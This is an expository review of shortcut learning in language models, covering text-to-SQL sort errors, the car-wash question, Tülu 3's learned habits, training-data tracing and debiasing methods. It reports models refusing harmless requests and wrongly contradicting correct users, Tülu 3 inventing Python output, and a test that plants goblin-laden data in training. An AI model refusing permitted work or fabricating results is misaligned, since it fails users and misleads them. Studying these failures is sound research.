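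Frequency may not be the cause, because the two sets also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o-mini was told to use "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other. The rare versions have an average US reading grade of 6.35, against 4.36 for the common ones, and their grammar is more deeply nested, so a child might also do worse on them.

The team replies that complexity and frequency are only weakly correlated, at about −0.08 for reading grade in the arithmetic problems. But that figure compares sentences from many different problems, and differences between the problems could hide the effect of rewording. The sets also still differ by two reading grades. For translation, the team compared pairs with equally deep grammar, and the common wordings still gave better results. This is good evidence that something besides grammatical depth matters in translation,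 but the team reports no such comparison for arithmetic.

The frequency score would also miss the problem with "from old to young". All four words are very common, so the phrase would score as easy. Spider seems to rarely pair the phrase with a column of birth dates, and a formula that scores each word separately can't detect that.

### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. Many language models recommended walking. A short distance is a familiar reason to walk, but the car has to be at the car wash. That fact is surely in the models' training data, so the question resembles the age-order problem, where a familiar phrase suggests one answer and another fact requires the opposite.

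Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that the right answer to this question doesn't prove much either, because a model that always recommends driving would also get it right. They therefore kept the cue but changed the condition, so that the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash and can walk there.

They began with seven open models, whose probabilities they could read directly. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score $s$ at each distance, the logarithm of the probability of "walk" minus that of "drive". A positive score means that the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed. If the need for a car settled the matter, the car-wash score would be negative and about the same at every distance. Instead, the results for all seven models looked roughly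 like this:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The need for a car weakened the model's preference for walking, but it didn't recommend driving to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometres.

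GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that consistently recommended driving to the car wash, but its curve had the same general shape. It favoured walking only slightly even for a coffee shop 10 metres away (0.9), so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer.

This closely resembles the additive model of the age-order problem, except that here a large enough $\delta$ would make the sum give the right answer to the car-wash question at every distance. The similarity between the curves is limited evidence about how the models reach their answers, since almost any two curves that fall with distance will be correlated. The fact that the car-wash curve falls at all is stronger evidence, because distance shouldn't affect the answer to that question.

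### Missing a condition and inventing one

For a broader test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices. The two versions in each pair differ only slightly. For example, one version might replace a couch with a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and the team kept only pairs in which these judges agreed that the change reversed the best choice. Ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

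The table shows how often some of the models chose the option that the condition requires, such as driving to the car wash, when the condition applied and when it didn't. A perfect model would score 100% and 0%, respectively.

| | Condition applies (%) | Condition removed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
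| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| People | 96 | 10 | 87 |

All ten models were more likely to act on a condition the researchers had removed than to miss one that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on the removed condition in 18% of the cases where there was one. It would have ranked first on a test containing only questions like the original car-wash one. The people's scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same judgements to choose which pairs to include.

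The models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, choosing correctly in 73% of those cases compared with 92% or more for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have a car's tyres replaced, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

The team tried three general instructions on four of the models, including requests to reason step by step and to list the necessary conditions first, but these helped little. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly improved the difference between the two versions, by four points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions left its score almost unchanged where the condition applied, but made it act on missing conditions more often.

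One-sided tests could also mislead in text-to-SQL. A fair test of sort order needs both directions and both kinds of column. Otherwise, a parser could pass by always sorting birth dates the same way.

### Reasoning models and disguised puzzles

Such cues still mislead some newer models. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 1,145 requests that contain plenty of numbers but can't be carried out, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model had to notice the problem and decline to make a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

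These scores are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the team kept rewriting the requests and selected versions that had made a model fail. The set also lacks matching requests that can be carried out, so a model that objected to everything would score very well. In the paired test, all the models tended to err toward objecting.

The models sometimes mentioned the problem and then made the plan anyway, as GPT-5.5 did in 21.7% of cases. When Wu and colleagues took failures of this kind and asked about the relevant fact again without the distracting task, the models could often supply it. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge that the models have. This is convincing for these cases, but it is weaker evidence about the cases where the models never mentioned the problem, because the models in the retested cases had already mentioned it.

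Familiar puzzles can act as cues too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that models scored nearly perfectly on famous probability puzzles, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the same puzzles were disguised. One of the puzzles is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant should switch to the remaining one. In a variant where switching is wrong, several models still gave switching as the answer. The parsers that kept `DESC` for birth dates made much the same mistake.

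Some reasoning models seem to take similar shortcuts when choosing how to approach a problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined smaller models trained to reason on solutions written by larger ones. Their choice of strategy correlated with irrelevant words in the problem rather than with its structure. Starting the solution with "Let" instead of "To" could also change the accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that the irrelevant words caused the choice of strategy, but the effect of the opening word is stronger evidence that superficial wording influences these models.

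### A misleading cue, a rare wording or a rare fact?

A wrong answer looks the same whether a misleading cue, a rare wording or a rare fact caused it. The three call for different tests:

| Cause | Example in a database question | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue: a familiar word or pattern outweighs something the model knows | "from old to young" leads to `DESC` although the column holds birth dates | remove or reverse the cue |
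| Rare wording: the model knows the fact but doesn't connect it with these words | a user asks for "curriculum" and the table has `course` | use a more common word with the same meaning |
| Rare fact: the model has had little or no chance to learn it | the database stores "state special school" as 'SSS' | state the fact |

A rare wording and a misleading cue can both contribute to the same error. For example, a word can be common in general but rare in a parser's training questions, as "nation" is in Spider, and the model may then fall back on a more familiar interpretation.

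Stating the relevant fact can help whatever the cause of the failure, so it is a poor way to tell the causes apart. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout improved by 16 points more than when they added an irrelevant clause of the same length, though it had presumably already learned that couches are heavy. The same uncertainty applies to BIRD's hints.

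Asking for the fact in a separate question is more informative. RAT-SQL + GAP could only write queries, so nobody could ask it whether someone born in 1961 is older than someone born in 1990. A current language model can answer that question and write the query. If it answers correctly but still sorts the singers in the wrong order, a missing fact isn't the cause. Replacing the birth dates with ages, and then reversing the phrase, would show whether the model is following the phrase alone.

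## Can a model's habit be traced to its training examples?

Researchers can trace a model's habit to its training examples if they can change the examples, retrain the model and check whether the habit changes too. In 2026 a team did this with Tülu 3, an open chat model that denied true facts about inventions, and traced much of the problem to about 250 training examples. Nobody seems to have done the same for the errors that text-to-SQL parsers make with domain knowledge.

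Gan and colleagues did not alter Spider to test whether its frequencies caused the "from old to young" errors. Even an exact count of the phrase would show only that the common pairing and the common error are correlated, and the preference for `DESC` could also come from pretraining. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes only the frequencies.

### What an experiment on training data needs

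*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure in which researchers choose test questions on which a model shows the behaviour, find the training documents that might be responsible, and change them. They then retrain from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and compare the retrained model with the original.

The team tried this on simple facts, such as the capital of France. They used OLMo 2, whose developers publish its checkpoints and training data. They hypothesized that a model learns such a fact from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France". For facts the model had just learned, they took the latest stretch of training, replaced every document that mentioned both names, and repeated that stretch.

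Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. When the team replaced every document that mentioned either name, the model didn't learn the facts at all, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents instead of at most 5%.

Documents with both names are therefore only one of the causes of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues count something as a cause if changing it measurably changes the behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't disappear. By that standard, skewed frequencies could be a cause of the parsers' sorting errors without explaining all of them.

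The result is convincing partly because accuracy on facts the team had not targeted hardly changed, so the retraining had not simply made the model worse overall. The team also ran each version of this experiment five times, because even identical runs gave slightly different models.

The order of the data can matter as well. *Pythia* (2023) repeated the last 7% of several models' training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which made the models' answers less stereotyped. It kept the documents in their original order so that a new order could not have caused the difference.

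### Fine-tuning on BIRD changes how models count

In text-to-SQL, Rafiei and colleagues have come closest to such an experiment. They fine-tuned language models on BIRD and tested them on Gretel, an artificially generated dataset with 5,850 test questions. For two of the models, they took the questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not afterwards, and counted how often certain SQL forms appeared in its answers. The last column gives the count for BIRD's training queries:

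| SQL form | Qwen-7B: before → after | CodeLlama-7B: before → after | BIRD training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `COUNT(*)` | 109 → 49 | 141 → 0 | 371 |
| `COUNT(column)` | 75 → 119 | 61 → 242 | 2,861 |
| A column followed by `SUM(…)` | 129 → 13 | 120 → 72 | 35 |
| `SUM(…)` alone | 63 → 209 | 55 → 95 | 1,168 |
| `CASE WHEN` | 8 → 40 | 4 → 33 | 776 |
| `UNION` | 2 → 23 | 1 → 9 | 22 |
| Subqueries | 19 → 69 | 70 → 65 | 723 |

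`COUNT(*)` counts all rows, while `COUNT(column)` counts only rows with a value in that column. BIRD's annotators used `COUNT(column)` almost eight times as often as `COUNT(*)`, and CodeLlama-7B stopped using `COUNT(*)` in these answers altogether after fine-tuning.

Queries for sums changed in a similar way. A model asked for the total investment in each region can return the regions with their totals or just the totals. Qwen-7B usually included the extra column before fine-tuning and usually left it out afterwards. In BIRD, sum queries without the extra column are 33 times as common as those with it.

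Leaving out the region makes the answer wrong if the reference query includes it. Switching between `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(id)` is often harmless, because both return the same number when no `id` is missing. If the team judged answers by running the queries, many of the wrong answers with a changed `COUNT` must have another cause. The most striking numbers in the table may therefore reflect a change of style more than a cause of errors.

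### What the counts leave out

The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it, so it omits those where a fine-tuned model used `COUNT(*)` and was still right. CodeLlama-7B's zero therefore doesn't show that the model stopped using `COUNT(*)` altogether. A count over all 5,850 test questions would have been more informative.

Some of the changes also wouldn't happen if the models merely copied BIRD's frequencies. Both models used `UNION`, which combines the results of two queries, more after fine-tuning, although it occurs only 22 times in BIRD's 9,428 training examples. CodeLlama-7B used slightly fewer subqueries after fine-tuning, although BIRD has plenty of them.

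As a rough control, Rafiei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Gretel's own training data. Most of the models' queries then became more like Gretel's and none became less so, so fine-tuning doesn't always push models towards BIRD's style. But BIRD and Gretel differ in their databases, questions and query complexity. Comparing them shows that the choice of dataset affects a model's SQL, but not that BIRD's tendency to use `COUNT(column)` caused the same tendency in the model.

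This would be easy to test directly. The team could use software to rewrite BIRD's `COUNT(column)` queries as `COUNT(*)` wherever both return the same number, then fine-tune the same model on the edited data. If the model then preferred `COUNT(*)`, the cause of its habit would be how often the form appears in the training data.

### Measuring how closely two sets of queries match

Rafiei and colleagues mainly wanted to predict whether a dataset would be worth fine-tuning on, so they needed to measure how similar two sets of queries are in structure.

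Their software first removes the names and values from each query, so that `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'` becomes `SELECT FROM WHERE =`. It then counts every run of up to 15 consecutive tokens in these templates, discarding fragments such as those without any SQL keyword. This gives each set of queries a list of patterns with their relative frequencies. To compare two lists, the team uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

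$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$ are the frequencies of pattern $i$ in the two sets. The divergence is zero if the frequencies are the same, and it grows when patterns that are common in $P$ are rare in $Q$. The team converts it into an alignment score,

$$A = e^{-D/c}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The constant $c$ is chosen so that no score falls below $1/e$, or about 0.37.

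Suppose there are only two patterns, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(column)`, and $c$ is 1. The target is the set of reference queries for the questions we want a model to answer:

| Set of queries | `COUNT(*)` | `COUNT(column)` | Divergence, with the target as $P$ | Alignment with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| The model's queries before fine-tuning | 70% | 30% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
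| Training data | 10% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.47 |

The alignment ratio is the training data's alignment divided by the model's, here 0.47 / 0.98, or 0.48. A ratio below 1 means the training data resemble the target less than the model's own queries do, so fine-tuning is likely to pull the model away from the target.

Calculated from the published scores, the ratio for CodeLlama-7B and BIRD's training data is about 1.5 when the target is BIRD's development set and 0.6 when it is Gretel. As expected, fine-tuning on BIRD raised the model's alignment with BIRD from 0.49 to 0.63 and lowered its alignment with Gretel from 0.68 to 0.46.

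### Does a better match bring better accuracy?

Execution accuracy tended to rise when the ratio was above 1, and to change little or fall when it was below. The correlation between the ratio and the change in accuracy was 0.62 for the CodeLlama models and 0.54 for the Qwen2 models. A correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. The samples were also small, since the reported significance levels imply only 12 data points for CodeLlama and 15 for Qwen2. The ratio could help someone choose between datasets, but it does not precisely predict how much accuracy will change.

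Before fine-tuning, alignment and accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 in both families. This doesn't show that matching the references' structure makes a model more accurate, because a model that answers more questions correctly will also tend to write queries that look more like the references.

The ratio did not predict results for the newer Qwen2.5-Coder models. Their accuracy changed by less than one point, and their alignment hardly changed. Rafiei and colleagues attribute this to strong pretraining, which left little for fine-tuning to improve. The alignment scores partly support this explanation. After fine-tuning on BIRD, all eight models in the comparison had an alignment with BIRD between 0.63 and 0.67, and the Qwen2.5-Coder models were already in that range before fine-tuning.

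But a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain why these models kept their alignment with Gretel. BIRD's data lowered the other five models' alignment with Gretel by 0.08 to 0.22, and could have lowered theirs too. Perhaps the newer models learned to use BIRD's style only on questions like BIRD's, or the fine-tuning changed them too little to matter. The habits of older models after fine-tuning don't reliably predict those of newer ones.

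### The inventions that Tülu 3 denied

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) changed individual kinds of training example. Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers usually assemble its data from separate chunks, each meant to produce one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in one chunk share an accidental feature, the model can learn to treat that feature as a cue for the behaviour.

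Tülu 3 is a good model to study because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. About 11,000 of the prompts are used to train the model to challenge a user's false assumptions. In about 250 of these, the user asks when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response explains that they didn't invent it.

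The trained model gave the same kind of response to questions about real inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

As in the age-order problem, the right response depends on both the wording and a fact, but a model can fit these 250 examples using the wording alone. They make up only 0.03% of the data, so their overall share can't explain their effect. The effect probably depends on their share of the questions worded this way, just as the parsers' problem would depend on how often "from old to young" is paired with ages rather than on how often the phrase occurs.

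To test the link, Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of false inventions, which it should deny, and true inventions, which it should accept. The model denied fewer true inventions when they removed false ones or added true ones. All the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so they had not just become more likely to accept any invention.

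The 250 examples were a cause by Nadkarni and colleagues' standard, but not the only one, because removing the rest of the 11,000-prompt chunk also made the model contradict users less often in general.

A second retraining test examined Tülu 3's habit of ending its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples have the same two-part format, and 93% of them contain the phrase. When the team deleted the phrase from all the training responses, the retrained model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When the team deleted it from only some responses, how often the model used the phrase depended on the mix of edited and unedited examples.

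Both tests are much better evidence of cause than the BIRD counts. Rafiei and colleagues compared a model before and after it trained on a whole dataset, so any feature of BIRD could have caused a change in the model's SQL. Murray and colleagues varied only one kind of example. The effect also changed with the number of those examples, which would be unlikely if something else had caused it.

### How the tracing works

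A keyword search may be enough to find the training examples to remove if the problem involves a distinctive name. For example, Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a search for that name found several training examples in which the response refuses to give the phone's technical details.

A cue such as formal language is harder to search for. For these cases the team built TURF, a tool that starts from a bad response and looks for its source. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, such as "provides code examples". Software then groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. After that, tracing a bad response takes four steps:

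1. A language model describes the response without being told what is wrong with it. A second model, which does know, picks out the features responsible.
2. The software finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that are closest in meaning to each of those features.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with them and counts how often each kind of prompt feature occurs.
4. Among the features of the prompt that caused the problem, it selects the one with the highest count as the likely trigger.

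Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in response to formally worded requests unrelated to programming. TURF identified formal and elaborate vocabulary as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding examples.

The count alone is weak evidence for this explanation because TURF doesn't compare it with how common the feature is in the data as a whole. A feature found in most prompts would get a high count for almost any response. TURF also always selects something, even if the true cause lies outside the fine-tuning data. The concentration of "elucidate" in coding examples is better evidence, but the team doesn't report retraining the model without those examples.

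### Formulas that set off imaginary calculations

The team investigated another of Tülu 3's habits by changing the test questions instead of the training data. One chunk of mathematics examples makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data. In that chunk, 23% of the prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics chunks, and 65% of the responses use SymPy, a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to make up the output.

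Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics problems without changing their meaning. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the output it invented was often wrong. This shows that the notation triggers the habit. That chunk is by far the most likely source of the habit because it combines LaTeX with SymPy, which is unusual, but the experiment doesn't prove that the model learned it there.

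In a similar test, the team added headings such as "Context:" to 1,500 logic questions, imitating some Tülu 3 training tasks that call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, was hardly affected. If the headings had simply made the questions harder, Qwen2-7B should have done worse too.

The LaTeX habit survived reinforcement learning, even though Tülu 3's training at that stage rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Other habits grew stronger or weaker in the later stages of training in ways the team couldn't predict, but they generally didn't disappear. A parser that picks up a shortcut in fine-tuning could likewise keep it through later reinforcement learning.

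### When the cause is a reward

Reinforcement learning can also create a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward signal that accidentally favoured such metaphors when ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality was being trained.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the other styles. The habit then spread to those styles through a feedback loop in training.

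A search through human-written examples might never have found this cause. Such a search could also miss the causes of shortcuts in text-to-SQL models trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire, a company that sells software for examining training data, describes testing its method by planting mentions of goblins in some of the preferred responses in a training set. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses on unrelated subjects. The software found the planted examples, and the researchers were able to remove their effect. This is a good way to test a tracing tool because the true cause is known in advance, but a planted cause is probably easier to find than an accidental one. For a real problem, invented web links, Goodfire's changes to the training only partly reduced the errors.

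### Why the examples with the highest scores may not be the cause

Another approach is to calculate how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. An influence function estimates how the model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates hold up when a model is retrained.

Researchers ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on how readily a model declines unanswerable questions, and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models tested, sometimes in the opposite direction to the estimate. Replacing the responses in these examples worked much better. When the new responses were refusals, the model declined more often, and the effect was larger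 than from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

The rewriting result is useful for changing a model, but it is weak evidence of where the original behaviour came from, because the new responses teach the behaviour directly. Deletion is the relevant test of origin, and deleting the highest-scoring examples usually had little effect. This may be because many other examples support the same behaviour. Deleting the false inventions may have worked for Tülu 3 because few other examples had the same wording.

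### Why the percentages for the newest models look so high

Murray and colleagues also looked for misplaced habits in commercial models from late 2025. They report that 100% of the selected prompts made Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 refuse a harmless request, and that 52% made Haiku wrongly contradict the user. The prompts came from a search designed to find failures, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use.

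The search tool, SURF, starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt features taken from Tülu 3's training data, such as being in Russian or asking for a yes or no. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of these features. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how badly it fails. SURF keeps the worst cases and draws their features more often in the next round.

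The team typically ran 15 of these searches in parallel, for 5 to 15 rounds each. They kept 75 of the resulting 27,000 to 81,000 prompts. A score of 100% therefore means that SURF found 75 failures among tens of thousands of prompts increasingly aimed at causing them. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 1% for refusals means that SURF found one. Even a score of zero wouldn't show that a model never fails, since the search can only combine features from its list.

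The failures are mostly repeatable. The team took the top 45 prompts from nine of the searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 responses to each version. The models still failed at average rates in the tens of per cent, except on the mathematics test. The failures became much rarer when the team added the detailed instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products, so users of those products would see fewer of them.

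When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In a similar test, it rejected 2+5=7 all 20 times when the question began "Is it correct that", but never when it began "Is it true that". The model could plainly do the sum, so the wording must have triggered the denial. The examples of false inventions suggest how training could produce such a habit, but Anthropic has not published Haiku's training data, so outsiders can't trace the cause or test it by retraining.

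### An experiment on "from old to young"

Spider is public and small, so a comparable experiment on parsers would be feasible. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) is a good model for it. The study tested whether BERT predicts the right form of an English verb, as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run". Verb form, like sort direction, is a choice between two outputs that depends on another part of the input.

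BERT often chose the more common form even when that form was wrong. In artificial sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common in training as the other, and 62.5% when it was at least 16 times rarer. But BERT also had fewer examples of the rare forms to learn from, so this comparison doesn't show whether the imbalance itself caused the errors.

The team therefore trained BERT from scratch many times. For 60 verbs, they fixed the number of sentences with one form at 100 or 1,000 and varied the number with the other form from 1 to 10,000. As the other form became more common, BERT made more errors on the form whose sentence count was fixed. At every ratio, a separate classifier was about equally good at telling from BERT's internal representation whether a verb was singular or plural. The imbalance led BERT to choose the wrong form even though its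 representation contained the information it needed about the verb.

For the parser, researchers would first count how often Spider's training questions pair each age phrase with an age or a birth date. They would then collect questions that don't name the column, such as "List the singers from oldest to youngest", and make two versions of each database. One version would store ages and the other birth dates, so their reference queries would sort in opposite directions. The question would stay the same, so neither unfamiliar wording nor a missing column name could explain a difference in the parser's results between the two versions.

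They would need two series of training sets:

- In the first, the total number of age-order questions stays at, say, 200, while the share that use birth dates goes from 10% to 90%.
- In the second, the number of birth-date questions stays at 20, while the number of age questions goes from 20 to 180. Unrelated questions make up the difference, so that every training set is the same size.

The second series corresponds to Wei and colleagues' experiment. Without it, we could not rule out that a parser improved as birth dates became more common simply because it had more examples of them.

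Each parser would start from the same pretrained weights and receive its other training questions in the same order. Five runs per training set would show how much the results vary by chance. The test would pair each phrase with each kind of column in new databases and record only the sort direction. Questions about sorting by price or height would be the control. With 200 test questions for each of the four combinations, the margin of error for a single run would be at most about seven percentage points.

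If Gan and colleagues were right about frequency, errors on birth dates should increase in the second series as age questions are added, even though the number of birth-date questions stays the same. The most informative result would come from the first series, when 90% of the questions use birth dates. A parser that follows the most common pairing should then sort birth dates correctly and start sorting ages in the wrong direction. If it still sorted ages correctly and made mistakes on birth dates, its preference for `DESC` would probably come from pretraining and not from Spider.

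## Do balanced data, added paraphrases or other training methods cure it?

Several remedies reduce the problem, but none has clearly solved it. On Spider-DK, the 2021 test of domain knowledge, the best-documented method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 70.9% to 77.2%. SQLoom scored at least 88.1%, but its published experiments don't show which part of its training improved its Spider-DK score.

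Some of the remedies work only if someone already knows about the fault:

| Remedy | What it changes | Must someone know the fault first? |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | which examples are in the training data | yes |
| Less weight for examples with biased words | how much each example counts | no |
| More weight for rare groups | how much each example counts | yes, unless software guesses the groups from the model's errors |
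| Synthetic questions and paraphrases | the amount and variety of data | no |
| Contrasting right and wrong queries | the training loss | no, but it works best on errors the model makes in training |
| Checking reasoning and queries | the training data and the final query | partly, because developers choose which errors to check for |
| Rewriting the user's question | the parser's input | no, but it takes many examples of success and failure |

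### Balancing the cues

Balancing means adding or removing examples until a cue no longer predicts the answer. VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, adds a second picture with a different answer for each question, so a model can't do well from the question alone. The text-to-SQL equivalent would be to ask each question about age order of two databases, one with ages and one with birth dates.

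In the invented training set of 100 questions, 90 of them about ages, the phrase rule reduced the loss from 69.3 to 32.5. Now suppose that each of the four combinations of phrase and column occurs 25 times. "From old to young" then goes with `DESC` only half the time, so neither the phrase nor the column alone helps predict the sort direction. A model that adds up the two cues can't get the loss below 69.3. Learning how they combine would remove all 69.3, about twice the 32.5 that remained after the phrase rule in the first set.

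Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can ever go far enough. Their example is a tiny training set for judging whether a text is positive:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the four word pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it would have to guess the label of "good" when it appears alone.

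Removing those cues would mean balancing pairs of words too, then groups of three, and so on. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that this eventually removes what the model is supposed to learn. In an exclusive-or, for example, the answer depends entirely on a pair of inputs, so balancing the pairs leaves nothing to learn.

This is a good argument against trying to remove every misleading correlation, but it matters less for a single known fault. The phrase and the column together determine the right sort direction, so there is no reason to balance the pairs. Balancing the phrase and the column separately removes the misleading correlation and leaves the correct rule. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some misleading correlations. It succeeded in the Tülu 3 retraining, where adding true inventions made the model deny fewer of them.

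They also object that balancing removes useful defaults. The answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year, but a model still needs a likely answer when the question omits the year. Similarly, if a column has an obscure name such as `a3`, descending order is a reasonable guess for "from old to young", but a parser trained on perfectly balanced data would have no basis for that guess.

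The larger practical problem is that someone has to notice each fault and write examples for it, and rare pairings of phrase and column probably number in the thousands. A large network could also memorise the balanced examples, though that would not bias it toward the wrong direction on a new database.

### Giving biased examples less weight

Another approach keeps the examples but changes their weights in training. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) defines a word as biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of them have the same label. Its main training set has 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions, and the model has to decide whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing. The word for "handy", for example, occurs in 35 pairs, and the questions match in 33 of them. About 41% of pairs contain a biased word, and models learned those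 pairs faster than the rest.

The method gives each biased word a score, which is the share of its most common label plus an amount that grows with the word's frequency. A pair's score $b$ is normally the average over its biased words. The pair's weight in the training loss is then

$$w = 1 - \beta\,\frac{b - b_{\min}}{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}$$

where $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores of any pair with a biased word. The most biased pairs get a weight of $1-\beta$, and pairs without biased words keep a weight of 1.

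The table shows percentage accuracy, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with the new weights. DuQM is a set of question pairs designed to be difficult. For HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, the team trained the models on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI.

| Model | Ordinary question pairs | DuQM | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.2 → 87.9 | 68.0 → 69.2 | 57.7 → 59.3 |
| ERNIE | 87.6 → 88.2 | 70.1 → 71.7 | 62.6 → 64.8 |
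| RoBERTa, large | 87.6 → 88.5 | 72.9 → 74.2 | 74.3 → 74.9 |

The gains are consistent but small. When the team trained BERT on MNLI instead, the method raised its HANS score only from 52.0% to 52.2%. Only 0.25% of MNLI's examples contain a biased word, so the method had almost nothing to adjust. Yet models trained on MNLI do learn to rely on word overlap, a shortcut that counting single words doesn't reveal.

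The method would probably do little for the age-order problem. It lowers the weight of every example that contains a biased word, including the exceptions. If "from old to young" counted as biased, the 90 age questions and the ten birth-date questions would all lose weight, and the ratio between them would stay at nine to one.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Worst-group training deals with that ratio directly by dividing the training data into groups by cue and label. Among MNLI pairs that contain a negation, 11,158 are contradictions, and in only 1,521 does the second sentence follow from the first. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction does badly on the smaller group, but average accuracy hides this.

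Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, compare several methods for BERT. Two of them need someone to label the groups:

- Group-DRO trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst.
- DFR trains the model normally, then retrains its last layer on a small set with labelled groups.

The other three have to guess which examples are the exceptions:

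- JTT trains one model, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples that the first got wrong.
- AFR retrains only the last layer, with more weight on examples the model handled poorly.
- CCR, Zhou and Zhu's own method, also retrains the last layer with more weight on the rarer outcomes, and favours internal features whose removal would change a correct answer.

The table gives percentage accuracy on all test examples and on the worst group. The first task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the misleading cues are mentions of gender or race.

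| Method | Comments: average | Worst group | MNLI: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6 | 57.4 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| Group-DRO | 88.9 | 69.9 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| DFR | 87.2 | 70.1 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| JTT | 91.1 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| AFR | 89.8 | 68.7 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CCR | 90.0 | 70.7 | 80.7 | 75.2 |

All five methods raised the worst group's accuracy on the comments by 11 to 13 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 5.4 points. Zhou and Zhu ran each of their own experiments only once, so differences of a point or two between the methods mean little.

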